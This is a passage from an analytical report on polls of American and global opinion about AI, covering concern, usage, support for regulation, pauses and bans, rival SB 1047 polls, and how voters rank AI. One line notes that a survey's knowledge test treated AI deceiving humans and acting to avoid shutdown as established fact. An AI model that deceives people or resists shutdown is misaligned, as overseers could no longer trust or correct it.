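| 2026 | 39 | 47 | 52 | 55 | 47 |

Concern on Pew's question rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023, then stayed almost level through June 2026. Younger and older people changed in opposite directions, which the national figure does not show. Among Americans aged 50 to 64, concern fell from 59% to 47% in three years, as the theory predicts. Most of that change was towards feeling equally concerned and excited, and the share who were mainly excited rose only from 7% to 8%.

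By contrast, concern among adults under 30 rose by 13 points over the same three years, and the share who were mainly excited fell from 17% to 11%. Some of this could reflect new people entering the age group, because a quarter of the birth years in it changed between 2023 and 2026. But Gallup also found that young people's attitudes worsened even while the national figure improved, and it attributed the improvement up to 2025 to older Americans.

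This result is the strongest evidence against the theory, which implies that fear fades first among the people who know AI best. In March 2026, 64% of the youngest adults in the Quinnipiac University Poll said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, compared with 29% of baby boomers.

Quinnipiac has a shorter series on whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In April 2025, 44% expected more harm and 38% more good. By March 2026 the figures were 55% and 34%, and they were similar in September, at 53% and 34%. From April 2025 to March 2026, the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. This could account for 7 of the 11 points by which "more harm" rose, and the drop in "more good" for the other four. Familiarity may have helped people form an opinion of AI, but if so, the opinion was usually unfavourable.

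Worry about jobs is a more likely cause of these changes than the summer's news of AI systems breaking into companies, because Quinnipiac and Gallup had finished their spring interviews before Anthropic's first disclosure. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 73% to 79% in Gallup's surveys, and from 56% to 70% on a similar question in Quinnipiac's. Among adults under 30, the share in Gallup's surveys rose from 62% to 75%, and this group also had the largest increase in the share who saw more harm than good from AI. If jobs were the main reason, the forecast that people would grow calmer was wrong for reasons that had little to do with extinction.

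One series contradicts the others. Just Capital (2026), a nonprofit that studies what the public expects of companies, found that the share of the public expecting AI to be a net positive for society within five years rose from 58% in autumn 2025 to 70% in April 2026. This is hard to reconcile with the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, in which only 17% expected a positive effect on the country over the next decade and 42% a negative one. Different answer options could explain much of the gap between these figures, but not why optimism rose in Just Capital's series while Gallup and Quinnipiac were finding more pessimism.

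Roser compared five US surveys that had recruited people at random, which reduced the risk of relying on one unusual poll. In all five, more people were negative about AI than positive. How large that lead was depended heavily on whether the survey offered a middle answer. Only 9% were positive in Pew's and Gallup's surveys, which offered one. In an October 2026 Ipsos poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, nearly everyone chose a side, and 57% thought AI was bad for society while 42% thought it was good.

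People without a firm view of AI may lean in its favor. If Gallup's question and the October one were equivalent, the 52% in Gallup's middle group would have split into about 18 points for "bad" and 33 for "good". The questions differ and were asked five months apart, but Quinnipiac's question also has no middle answer, and it too gets a much higher positive share than Gallup's. Strong views in the October poll were mostly negative, with 17% calling AI extremely bad for society and 2% extremely good.

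### Using AI and approving of it

Americans accepted AI much more readily in their behaviour than in their opinions. NORC (2026), a research organisation, found that the share of people who never used AI for personal activities fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November, while the share who used it daily rose from 14% to 21%. Mitchell (2026) reported Pew figures showing that the share of Americans who used chatbots grew from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026. Only 16% of Americans expected AI to affect society for the better.

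Quinnipiac asked about both AI use and expected harm in the same surveys. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of people who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who had used it to analyse data rose from 17% to 27%. The share who expected AI to do harm rose by 11 points over the same period. Trust in the information AI produces hardly changed, and in 2026 only 21% thought they could rely on it most or almost all of the time.

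People can reasonably use a technology and disapprove of its effects. A commuter may drive to work every day and think that cars have ruined the city. Refusing to drive would greatly inconvenience him and barely reduce the traffic. A student who thinks chatbots are bad for education is in much the same position if her classmates use them.

People also rate AI's effects on themselves more favorably than its effects on society. In the October poll, described in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 50% said AI was good for them personally, while 42% said it was good for society. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, found a wider gap over risk in a survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025. On a five-point scale, 49% rated AI's risks to society at one of the top two levels, but only 24% rated the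 risks to themselves that high. Respondents rated the benefits about the same for themselves and for society.

Polling on jobs shows the same pattern. In March 2026, 70% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce job opportunities, while 30% of employed Americans were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. Personal experience can reassure someone that a chatbot writes decent letters and hasn't yet harmed her, but she can learn very little from it about the labour market in ten years.

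This gap makes Altman's forecast look half right when applied to the AI of 2026. He predicted that people would be startled by AGI and then get on with their lives. People did make AI part of their routines, but they were still worried about it.

By mid-2025, Americans were evenly divided over the historical analogy behind the tech-panic theory, Grady and Castro's view that AI resembles earlier inventions. BetaNews' *Half of Americans think AI is a threat, the other half don't* (2025) describes a Gallup survey in which 49% called AI just the latest in a long line of technologies that people would learn to use to improve their lives. Another 49% said it was very different from earlier advances and threatened to harm humans and society.

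### Users and non-users

If using AI calms people, users should be calmer than non-users, and in some surveys they are. The survey by Google and Ipsos found that 86% of heavy users were excited about AI rather than concerned, compared with 69% of all users and 29% of non-users. Gault (2026) reported in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* that, in a 37-country poll by Gallup and Microsoft that year, people who used AI more also generally trusted it more and felt better about it.

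In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 63% of frequent AI users were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of people who never used AI. According to Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026), 68% of daily users in the United States told Gallup that they were worried.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Google's figures for excitement and concern add up to 100% in each group, so a person who felt both was counted under only one. YouGov asked only about concern over extinction. In March 2026, Quinnipiac asked about excitement and concern separately and grouped the answers by how much people said they knew about AI. Knowledge isn't the same as use, but the results show how both patterns can appear at once.

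| Self-rated knowledge of AI | Very or somewhat excited | Very or somewhat concerned | Very concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 44% | 79% | 50% |
| A good amount | 44% | 83% | 39% |
| Just some | 37% | 83% | 35% |
| Hardly anything | 12% | 70% | 31% |

People who said they knew the most about AI were far more excited about it than those who knew hardly anything, and also more likely to be very concerned. A pollster who made them choose one feeling might well conclude that knowledge brings enthusiasm, but would conclude that it brings concern if the poll asked only about strong concern.

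Neither kind of gap shows that using AI changes people's minds about it. People who already like AI are more likely to start using it, and those who try it and dislike it may stop. In YouGov's poll, the gap in concern between the youngest and oldest adults was slightly larger than the gap between frequent users and people who never used AI. If young people were also more likely to use AI, age could account for much of the gap between those two groups of users and non-users.

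A change in who uses AI can even reverse the gap in worry between users and non-users without anyone changing their mind. In a hypothetical town of 100 people, 40 worry about AI. At first, 10 of the worried people and 40 of the others use it, so 20% of the 50 users are worried, compared with 60% of the 50 non-users, and using AI appears to calm people. Then employers start to require it, and 20 more worried people become users. Now 30 of the 70 users (43%) are worried, compared with 10 of the 30 non-users (33%), so using AI appears to make people more worried.

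Pablo Diego-Rosell, the Gallup scientist who wrote up the 37-country study, said the study's biggest unanswered question was whether experience with AI makes people comfortable with it or people who are already comfortable are more willing to use it. Researchers could test this by interviewing the same people before and after they start using AI, or by giving AI to a randomly chosen group and comparing them with the rest.

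If the whole difference between users and non-users in Google's survey came from use, becoming a user would cut a person's chance of being mainly concerned from 71% to 31%. The 16-point rise in American chatbot use between 2024 and 2026 should then have lowered national concern by about six points (0.16 × 40), but on Pew's question it rose by one. Google's percentages are global and its question differs from Pew's, so this calculation is only illustrative. Still, either use calms people much less than the raw gap suggests, or something else, such as fear for jobs, raised concern enough to cancel the effect.

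### Countries where people are calmer

The forecast of calm was more accurate outside the United States. Chalfant (2026) reported in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* that positive feelings about AI outnumbered negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries that Gallup and Microsoft polled, all except the United States, Egypt and Palestine. Diego-Rosell described worry about AI as "a uniquely Western phenomenon", with the Netherlands, Canada, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta ranking near the top for worry. His results did not yet include Germany, France or India.

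Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) covers 32 countries and shows a similar division. People in Asia and Latin America were more excited, and people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Averaged across countries, about as many people said AI made them excited as said it made them nervous, and many said both. According to the survey's New Zealand edition, Ipsos' *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), adults under 35 were the most likely to be excited, at 56%, and also the most likely to be nervous, at 52%.

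The regional pattern has exceptions. A Pew Research Center (2025) survey of 25 countries found that about half of adults in Brazil were more concerned than excited about AI, about the same share as in the United States, Italy, Australia and Greece. South Korea, a rich country, had the lowest share, at 16%. The typical figure was 34%. In most of the countries, older people were more concerned than younger ones. In Greece, 59% of older people were more concerned than excited, compared with 18% of younger people. The gap between age groups in the United States was already small.

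Familiarity could explain some of the differences between countries. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that 57% of people in emerging economies trusted AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced ones, and that people in emerging economies also reported more training in AI and a better understanding of it. Singapore is among the countries more optimistic about AI, and Economics Observatory cites Microsoft estimates that over 60% of people there use it, compared with about 35% in the United Kingdom. But Americans are among the most negative people in the world about AI, even though the same article cites a survey in which 55% of American adults used AI tools.

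Other explanations do not involve AI use. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* linked excitement about AI to people's economic outlook. Diego-Rosell suggested that people who are already anxious or stressed may carry that feeling over to a new technology, which could apply in Palestine and Egypt and perhaps in the United States.

The calm countries also support the tech-panic theory less than they appear to. Calm in a single survey doesn't show that an earlier fear has faded, and much of it can't have come from experience with AI. ABC Color's *Un estudio global revela que la mayoría aún no usa IA* (2026) reported that 57% of the people in the Gallup and Microsoft study had never used it. Ipsos, which repeats its survey every year, found that attitudes have changed little since a sudden shift between 2022 and 2023. Lippert's *Globally, More People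 Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026), which reports a Pew poll of 37 countries, found that awareness of AI was growing and that concern was rising in some places.

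## Polls on regulation, slowing down and bans

Between 2024 and 2026, Americans used AI more and grew more pessimistic about it. In polls about what companies and the government should do, nearly all respondents supported rules in general, but fewer supported measures with greater downsides. Only a minority wanted a permanent ban on the most powerful AI.

### Rules in general

The Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026 found that 91% of adults thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, including 74% who thought it very important. "Guardrails" is easy to support because it could mean anything from a warning label to a licensing system. But a more specific proposal had nearly as much support, with 86% in favour of requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed.

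*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Another 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. Among Democrats, 88% supported maintaining the rules, compared with 79% of Republicans and 79% of independents.

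Gallup's partner in the survey, the Special Competitive Studies Project, is a think tank that works to keep the United States ahead in technologies such as AI. It had no obvious motive to inflate support for rules, but the question's wording may have done so. "Maintain" implies that the rules already exist, which makes keeping them sound like the cautious choice. Respondents could also have chosen the rules because they were worried about data security rather than catastrophe.

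Campaigners at the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) got almost the same number. *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* reported that 81% of voters in toss-up House districts and states with competitive Senate races preferred guardrails. Between 6% and 8% wanted no regulation. The sponsor seems to make little difference to the result on a question this general.

Most people would not give up much by accepting slower AI development, and someone who already thinks AI is moving too fast would lose nothing from standards that slow it down. The Quinnipiac and Gallup questions therefore show that people want rules, but not how much they would give up to get them.

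People agree much less about who should write the rules. In Gallup's survey, where they could choose more than one answer, 54% chose the government and 53% wanted companies to agree on a shared set, while 16% would let each company write its own. Independent experts were the most popular choice to test AI systems before release, at 72%, compared with 48% for the government. In September 2026, 74% told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reported that 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly.

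Most people think the government should do more to regulate AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% thought the government had done too little, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. On a similar question, Quinnipiac University (2026) recorded 69% in April 2025 and 74% in March 2026. Most of that small rise could come from undecided people making up their minds, since the share who gave no answer fell from 16% to 13%.

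Nearly three years after Grady and Castro advised lawmakers to wait for fear of generative AI to subside, demand for regulation showed no sign of weakening. That contradicts their forecast, unless fear has yet to peak.

### Slowing down

About six in ten Americans think AI is moving too fast, and the figure barely changed during 2026. It was 63% in February, according to the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and 63% again in a YouGov poll in July. In both polls, only 2% thought AI was advancing too slowly. The Associated Press and NORC surveyed 2,140 adults in the last week of September, and 64% said too fast and 8% too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27% thought the pace was about right (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

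These polls show no sign of the surge in alarm that journalists described in mid-September, after industry insiders warned of extinction. But the comparison is rough because the pollsters handled undecided people differently. In Pew's survey, 16% were not sure, while nearly everyone in the September survey chose one of the three speeds. Some people who said "about right" in September might have said "not sure" to Pew.

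The parties moved apart on whether AI was advancing too quickly. In July, 68% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans told YouGov that it was. In the September survey, the figures were 76% and 54%. Different pollsters ran the two surveys, so the change may be smaller than it looks, but answers to YouGov's question about extinction show the same pattern among liberals and conservatives.

Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry had opposed in his failed run for Congress, launched a new organisation in September 2026, along with a poll of 1,502 registered voters. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that half of them said AI was moving too fast. That figure is lower than in other polls, although the sponsor had a reason to want a high one. The poll also found that voters of both parties thought the American public should decide AI's future, rather than billionaires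 in Silicon Valley, but the options offered made that answer easy to choose.

People who say AI is moving "too fast" are not necessarily asking anyone to slow it down, and they can have many reasons for saying so. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned *The Terminator*, and said there was nothing he could do to control AI.

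Quinnipiac's September question is more useful because it is about what companies should do. Given four options, 30% of people chose stopping the development of powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose slowing down. The total of 77% is well above the 64% who called the pace too fast in the same month. Some of the difference may come from the answer options. Two of Quinnipiac's four options meant going slower, compared with one of three when people are asked whether the pace is too fast, about right or too slow, so people who choose more or less at random would add more to Quinnipiac's figure.

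CBS News reached the same conclusion in mid-September, that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

These results contradict one of Steven Byrnes's two predictions, that voters would resist slowing AI research because they like its benefits. Most voters like the benefits, as later polls confirmed, but still want AI to slow down.

### Pauses

Support for a pause was already high in April 2023, in the weeks after the open letter that called for one. YouGov asked about a pause using several wordings and found 58% to 61% in favour and 19% to 23% against. Rethink Priorities used what it considered a more neutral description and estimated that 51% of adults would support a pause, 25% would oppose it and 20% were neutral. Support was seven to ten points lower with this description, but still about twice as high as opposition.

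The Future of Life Institute, which had published that open letter, surveyed 2,000 adults in the autumn of 2025. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reported that 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe. A year later, only 30% of respondents to Quinnipiac's poll chose to stop development.

The two figures are compatible because the institute's respondents rated each approach separately. Someone who would like AI to slow down can say yes to a pause when asked only about that, but choose "slow down" when it is also an option. The 64% measures how many people would accept a pause, and the 30% is closer to the share who prefer one.

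Separate ratings also encourage acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever is proposed, and the survey results show a clear sign of it. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the full report by the public affairs firm that ran the survey, 52% of people who work in AI supported unrestricted development. Three other approaches were more popular with them. Heavy regulation was the most popular, so it must also have had at least 52% support. The two figures add up to more than 100%, so some of these people supported both.

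In 2023, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum feared that calls for a total shutdown would alienate people. The poll questions about pauses differ too much to show a trend, and none looked separately at people who had heard such calls. But support for a pause would probably not have reached 64% two and a half years later if the calls had put many people off.

### Bans

The 2025 survey also has the clearest evidence of public opinion on a ban. Respondents read that superhuman AI would greatly exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to the usual definition of superintelligence. They also read that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks. They then chose how superhuman AI should be developed, if at all.

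The Future of Life Institute emphasised that 64% of respondents said superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits the 64% into 30% for "never" and 34% for "only after confirmation of safety". Transformer disclosed that the institute is a donor to its publisher.

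Only the 30% clearly favour a permanent ban. The other 34% set a condition, and that answer could come from an optimist who expects engineers to solve the safety problem in three years or a pessimist who expects them never to solve it.

Opposition was weaker to "expert-level" AI, which would match skilled professionals across many kinds of work: 17% said it should never be developed, and 40% wanted proof of safety first. Respondents seem to have distinguished between the two descriptions, which is some evidence that they were not just objecting to anything called advanced AI.

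Bryson Gillette also found that people who scored higher on a test of what AI can already do were more cautious. Among the highest scorers, 72% said superhuman AI should wait for proof of safety or never be built, compared with 49% of the lowest scorers. But people inclined to believe alarming claims would have scored higher, because the test counted it as correct to say that AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down. People who called themselves experts were more open to unrestricted development, and 46% of them supported it.

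In late September 2026, Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, and that 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The 58% did not necessarily want a permanent ban, since some might accept superintelligence from a public laboratory or from a company that had proved it safe.

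*68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports a higher figure. The bill, which has not become law, combines a pause on advanced AI with a ban on superintelligence. The 68% figure doesn't measure support for the ban alone, and the result from a year earlier, when 30% said "never", suggests that this support would be lower.

In late 2023 Bostrom thought a ban on advanced AI was unlikely but more likely than before. The polls are consistent with his view, since support of three in ten is well short of a majority but far too high to call fringe. Most Americans do not want to go as far as the indefinite worldwide halt that Yudkowsky demanded in TIME.

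### When a question mentions a cost

Opponents of strict rules most often argue that China would overtake the United States. Mentioning this seems to reduce support for caution only slightly. In a Fox News poll described in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Gallup's survey asked people to choose between rules and speed without naming a rival, and 10% of those with an opinion chose speed. Speed was about twice as popular when the question named a rival, although the two polls differed in other ways too.

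Many people want the United States to lead other countries in AI and to have strict rules for it. In the Gallup survey, 79% said it was important for their country to have more advanced AI than others. When the Associated Press and NORC asked how important various goals should be to the government, about eight in ten called human control of AI extremely or very important, and slightly under half said the same of competing with China. Republicans gave competition more weight than Democrats did, but large majorities in both parties wanted human control.

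It is harder to tell whether people would accept losing some of AI's benefits. In the 2025 survey, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, and 60% said the same of competing with other countries. For superhuman AI, 66% called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop it, while 23% called it a bad reason, perhaps because they doubted the risk or were confused by the negatives in the question. People rated each benefit and risk separately, so the results can't show how many would accept a later cure for cancer in return for safer AI.

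Concern about jobs can raise or lower support for AI regulation. In a national poll by the Associated Press and NORC, about eight in ten adults said the government should make protecting workers a high priority in its approach to AI, which helps the case for regulation. But a pollster can also describe regulation as a threat to jobs. California business leaders tried this in 2024, and it worked better than the references to China.

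### Rival polls on SB 1047

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers who spent more than $100 million on training an AI model to prepare safety plans against mass casualties and other disasters. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month.

Pollsters' estimates of Californians' support for the bill that summer ranged from 28% to 77%. The highest figure comes from the *California Likely Voter Survey*, which the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety commissioned in May. The center co-sponsored the bill. AIPI, which also wanted the bill to pass, found 59% support in July, 65% in early August and 70% later that month. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, publicised the 28% figure.

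The table compares the Chamber's question with AIPI's first one and a later version that AIPI wrote with Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was sceptical of regulating AI. The wording comes from AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024), and AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

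| | AIPI, July | Rosenblatt for the Chamber, August | AIPI with Ball, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the bill would do | Make companies "conduct safety tests" and create liability for "catastrophic harm" | "create a new California state regulatory agency" | Require "safety protocols" and audits; create a state board; allow lawsuits |
| Argument for it | AI could aid cyberattacks and the making of biological weapons | None | AI could aid cyberattacks and the making of biological weapons |
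| Argument against it | "fear mongering"; "red tape" that will "push companies outside of California" | "tens of millions of dollars in fines" for "small startup companies"; "taking investment and jobs away from California" | "centralization of power within the AI industry"; harm to open-source AI |
| Support | 59% | 28% | 62% |
| Oppose | 20% | 46% | 25% |

Just before the question, the Chamber's respondents read that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in California within five years. They read nothing about safety tests or catastrophes. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, told The American Prospect that the survey was a "push poll", a campaign message disguised as a survey. The Chamber replied that the question came directly from the bill's language on penalties. But small startups do not spend $100 million to train a model, so few if any of them would have faced those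 fines.

AIPI's results help explain why the Chamber's wording worked. In July it asked about eight elements of the bill separately. Emergency shutdown capabilities had 73% support and liability for catastrophic harm had 70%. A new state division to oversee developers was the least popular element, at 53%. The Chamber's question opened with the new agency and left out shutdowns and liability.

AIPI's July question was fairer because it included both sides, but it was not neutral either. It presented the bill as being about testing and accountability before giving any criticism, and it began the critics' case with innovation and "fear mongering" instead of a concrete harm.

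Most people who answered these polls probably knew little about the bill beyond what the pollster told them. When AIPI asked in July, without restating the arguments, whether legislators should vote for it, 47% said yes, 15% said no and 38% were not sure. Such weakly held opinions resemble the "non-attitudes" that Converse found in the 1950s. A poll's sponsor can influence answers about the bill much more than answers about whether AI needs rules at all.

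The joint poll of 1,018 likely voters is the best guide to how much support remains when the wording is fairer. On the first question, majorities of Democrats, Republicans (53%) and independents supported the bill. AIPI and Ball then gave the same people further arguments, such as whether laws should concentrate on current harms, and 54% agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. Finally, they named prominent people and groups on each side, including Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk as supporters and Nancy Pelosi as a critic, and 48% sided with the supporters and 33% with the critics.

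The supporters' lead therefore fell from 37 points to 26 and then to 15 as people heard more of the debate, and by the third question they no longer had a majority. However, only the first question asked about the bill itself. Ball's main objections, about open-source AI and concentrated power, also differed from the Chamber's. A balanced question that mentioned lost jobs might have produced a closer result.

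Wording affected answers about whether California should act alone just as much. The Chamber's poll asked only where policies on safe AI were best addressed, and 51% chose the federal level and 25% the state level. The joint poll asked what should happen if Congress did not act, and 47% wanted California to take the lead, while 34% thought that only the federal government should regulate AI.

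## How high AI ranks among voters' priorities

In October 2026, 35% of American adults told the Associated Press and NORC that AI was among the most important issues for their vote, as EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported. A month earlier, only 1% had mentioned technology when Gallup asked for the country's most important problem, according to the running table in Gallup's *Most Important Problem*. The gap almost certainly reflects the pollsters' different ways of measuring priority rather than a 34-point change in opinion within a month. The method can put the same issue high in a ranking or close to the bottom.

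### Three ways to measure priority

Pollsters can ask people to name a problem in their own words, choose from a list, or rate each issue separately, and the choice of format can greatly change the result. Suppose that 100 voters all care most about prices, then health care, then immigration, then AI, and consider all four very important. None of them would name AI as the most important problem, or choose it from a list if they could pick only two issues. But all 100 would call AI very important if they rated each issue separately.

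Real polls show a similar effect for other issues. In April 2026, Pew Research Center asked Americans whether each of 13 issues was a very big problem (*How views of the problems facing the nation have shifted over time*, 2026). Gallup asked a different sample its open-ended question the same month. The table compares nine issues that appear in both polls, though Gallup's categories are sometimes broader.

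| Problem | Pew: a very big problem | Gallup: named without a list |
|---|---|---|
| Affordability of health care | 73% | 3% |
| Inflation | 66% | 11% |
| Federal budget deficit | 64% | 2% |
| Drug addiction | 55% | Below 0.5% |
| Gun violence | 49% | Below 0.5% |
| Violent crime | 47% | 2% |
| Climate change | 39% | 1% |
| Illegal immigration | 38% | 11% |
| Unemployment | 36% | 2% |

More than half of Americans rated drug addiction a very big problem in Pew's survey, but hardly anyone named it when Gallup asked an open-ended question. Immigration ranked near the bottom of Pew's ratings but near the top of Gallup's answers. A rating counts everyone whose concern passes a certain level, while an open-ended question counts only people who put the issue ahead of nearly everything else, so it favours issues that a minority feels strongly about. For example, 60% of Republicans called illegal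 immigration a very big problem, compared with 17% of Democrats.

Pew did not include AI among the 13 problems it asked about. In Gallup's April poll, technology got 1%, slightly more than drugs or guns. Many people worry about drugs and guns despite those low scores, so technology's low score is compatible with widespread concern, though it does not prove it.

When polls ask people to choose from a list of issues, the results depend on how many they may choose. In Echelon Insights' *December 2025 Omnibus Topline* (2025), 8% of people picked health care as the biggest issue facing the country, but 18% picked it first or second. For the cost of living, the figures were 26% and 44%. The share of people who pick an issue as one of their top two is usually about twice the share who pick it first.

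AI's ranking also depends on whether a poll lists it. Rasmussen Reports' *Midterm Issues* (2026) asked likely voters in February which issue would matter most to their vote and offered eight answers, from the economy to climate change, but AI was not among them. Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026) did list AI in a May survey of 1,500 likely voters in closely contested congressional districts, and 1% chose it as the one issue that Congress should make its top priority. People normally choose an issue more often when it is listed, so this is a poor result for AI.

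But only 2% of voters in Navigator's poll chose the conflict with Iran, while in October 64% of adults told the Associated Press and NORC that the war was among the most important issues for their vote. The two polls covered different populations, and the war may have become more important to people between them. Such a change probably doesn't explain a thirtyfold gap, since the share naming war in the Middle East on Gallup's question rose only from 5% in May to 7% in September.

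Open-ended questions raise a different problem, because someone has to sort the answers into categories. In April, Napolitan News (2026) found that 29% of voters named the economy as the most important issue in their own words. Iran got 12%, foreign policy 10% and war 3%, for a combined 25%. Answers about AI could also be split among categories. Gallup has no category for AI alone, only "advancement of computers/technology", which could also include complaints about phones or social media. An answer that robots will take everyone's jobs might be counted under unemployment.

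### Gallup's monthly question

Gallup telephones a random sample of at least 1,000 adults each month and lets them name more than one problem. In July 2026, according to Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026), the answers added up to 133%, so most people named one problem and some named two or more. The next table shows the percentage of adults who named technology and some of the main competing problems through 2026.

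| Month | Technology | All economic problems | Government and poor leadership | Immigration | War in the Middle East |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Below 0.5 | 28 | 32 | 10 | 1 |
| February | Below 0.5 | 25 | 29 | 20 | Below 0.5 |
| March | Below 0.5 | 32 | 28 | 14 | 5 |
| April | 1 | 32 | 28 | 11 | 8 |
| May | Below 0.5 | 37 | 26 | 8 | 5 |
| June | Below 0.5 | 36 | 26 | 9 | 4 |
| July | Below 0.5 | 28 | 28 | 12 | 3 |
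| August | 1 | 38 | 25 | 10 | 5 |
| September | 1 | 31 | 30 | 10 | 7 |

In July, a share below 0.5% meant fewer than six of the 1,200 people Gallup interviewed, so the changes between 1% and "below 0.5%" may be due entirely to chance.

Rounding also hides any slow trend. Gallup (2026) shows technology at 1% in December 2025, which makes four readings of 1% in the ten polls from then until September. If the unrounded share was between 0.5% and 1.5% in each of those four polls, and between just above zero and 0.5% in each of the other six, the average over the ten months was between 0.2% and 0.9%, compared with about 0.4% in late 2024. The share of Americans who named technology could therefore have doubled in two years or fallen by half, but its average cannot have reached 2%.

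The September poll began on 1 September, a week before David Coxon's public warning. Some interviews probably took place before the alarm that followed, so the 1% is a weak test of whether that alarm moved AI up the list. Economic worries were still prominent after the election. EconoTimes' *U.S. Satisfaction With Country's Direction Falls to 18% in Gallup Poll* (2026) listed inflation and the broader economy among the leading concerns in Gallup's survey of 1,002 adults, conducted from 4 to 19 November.

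### Ratings before the midterm elections

Americans gave AI much more weight when they rated issues one by one before the elections of 3 November 2026. The Associated Press and NORC surveyed 1,119 adults between 8 and 12 October. The economy was among the most important issues for 85%, the cost of living for 84%, health care for 69%, the Iran war for 64% and AI for 35%. These figures add up to 337%, so people gave this rating to more than three of the five issues on average, and those who gave it to AI generally gave it to several others too. About two weeks earlier, 64% had told the same pollsters that AI was developing too fast, so at most about half of that group treated AI as a major voting issue.

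*Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026), a Pew report of 8 October, found that 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote, almost the same share as in that poll.

Gallup used a stricter rating and found lower figures for every issue. Saad (2026) reports in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that voters ranked the economy, health care and the Iran war highest, and that Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did. Among registered voters interviewed between 1 and 19 October, 47% called the situation in Iran extremely important to their vote for Congress. Khatib (2026), in *Key Issues Shaping American Voters’ Choices*, gives 50% each for the economy and health care, apparently from the same poll. The construction of data centres, which house the computers that run AI, was extremely important to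 30%.

That score is high for a subject that barely appears in Gallup's open-ended answers. But a voter may object to a data centre because of noise, water or electricity bills without ever having thought about extinction, so the score is better evidence that AI had become a political issue than that AI catastrophe had become one.

| Method | Poll | AI | Another issue in the same poll |
|---|---|---|---|
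| Name the country's main problem | Gallup, September 2026 | 1% (all technology) | Cost of living, 13% |
| Pick one priority from a list | Navigator Research, May 2026 | 1% | Government corruption, 15% |
| Rate each issue "extremely important" | Gallup, October 2026 | 30% (data-centre construction) | Iran, 47% |
| Rate each issue among "most important" | Associated Press and NORC, October 2026 | 35% | Economy, 85% |

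AI trails other issues on every measure, but by very different amounts. Ratings can also show a rise that the open-ended question misses, because an issue can climb from thirtieth place to tenth without becoming anyone's first answer. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* describes a poll in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues. AI had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue, and had passed guns, climate change, child care, gas prices and abortion. The poll therefore supports both the claim that voters neglect AI and the claim that they are rapidly noticing it.

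In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 6% of senior congressional staff thought AI or data centres would be among voters' three most important issues.

### Forecasts of the Gallup figure

Numerical forecasts of public attention that can be checked later are rare in this subject, but Gallup's question led to some. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, the website AI Digest invited people to predict AI's progress over the coming year. One of its questions was what percentage of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025.

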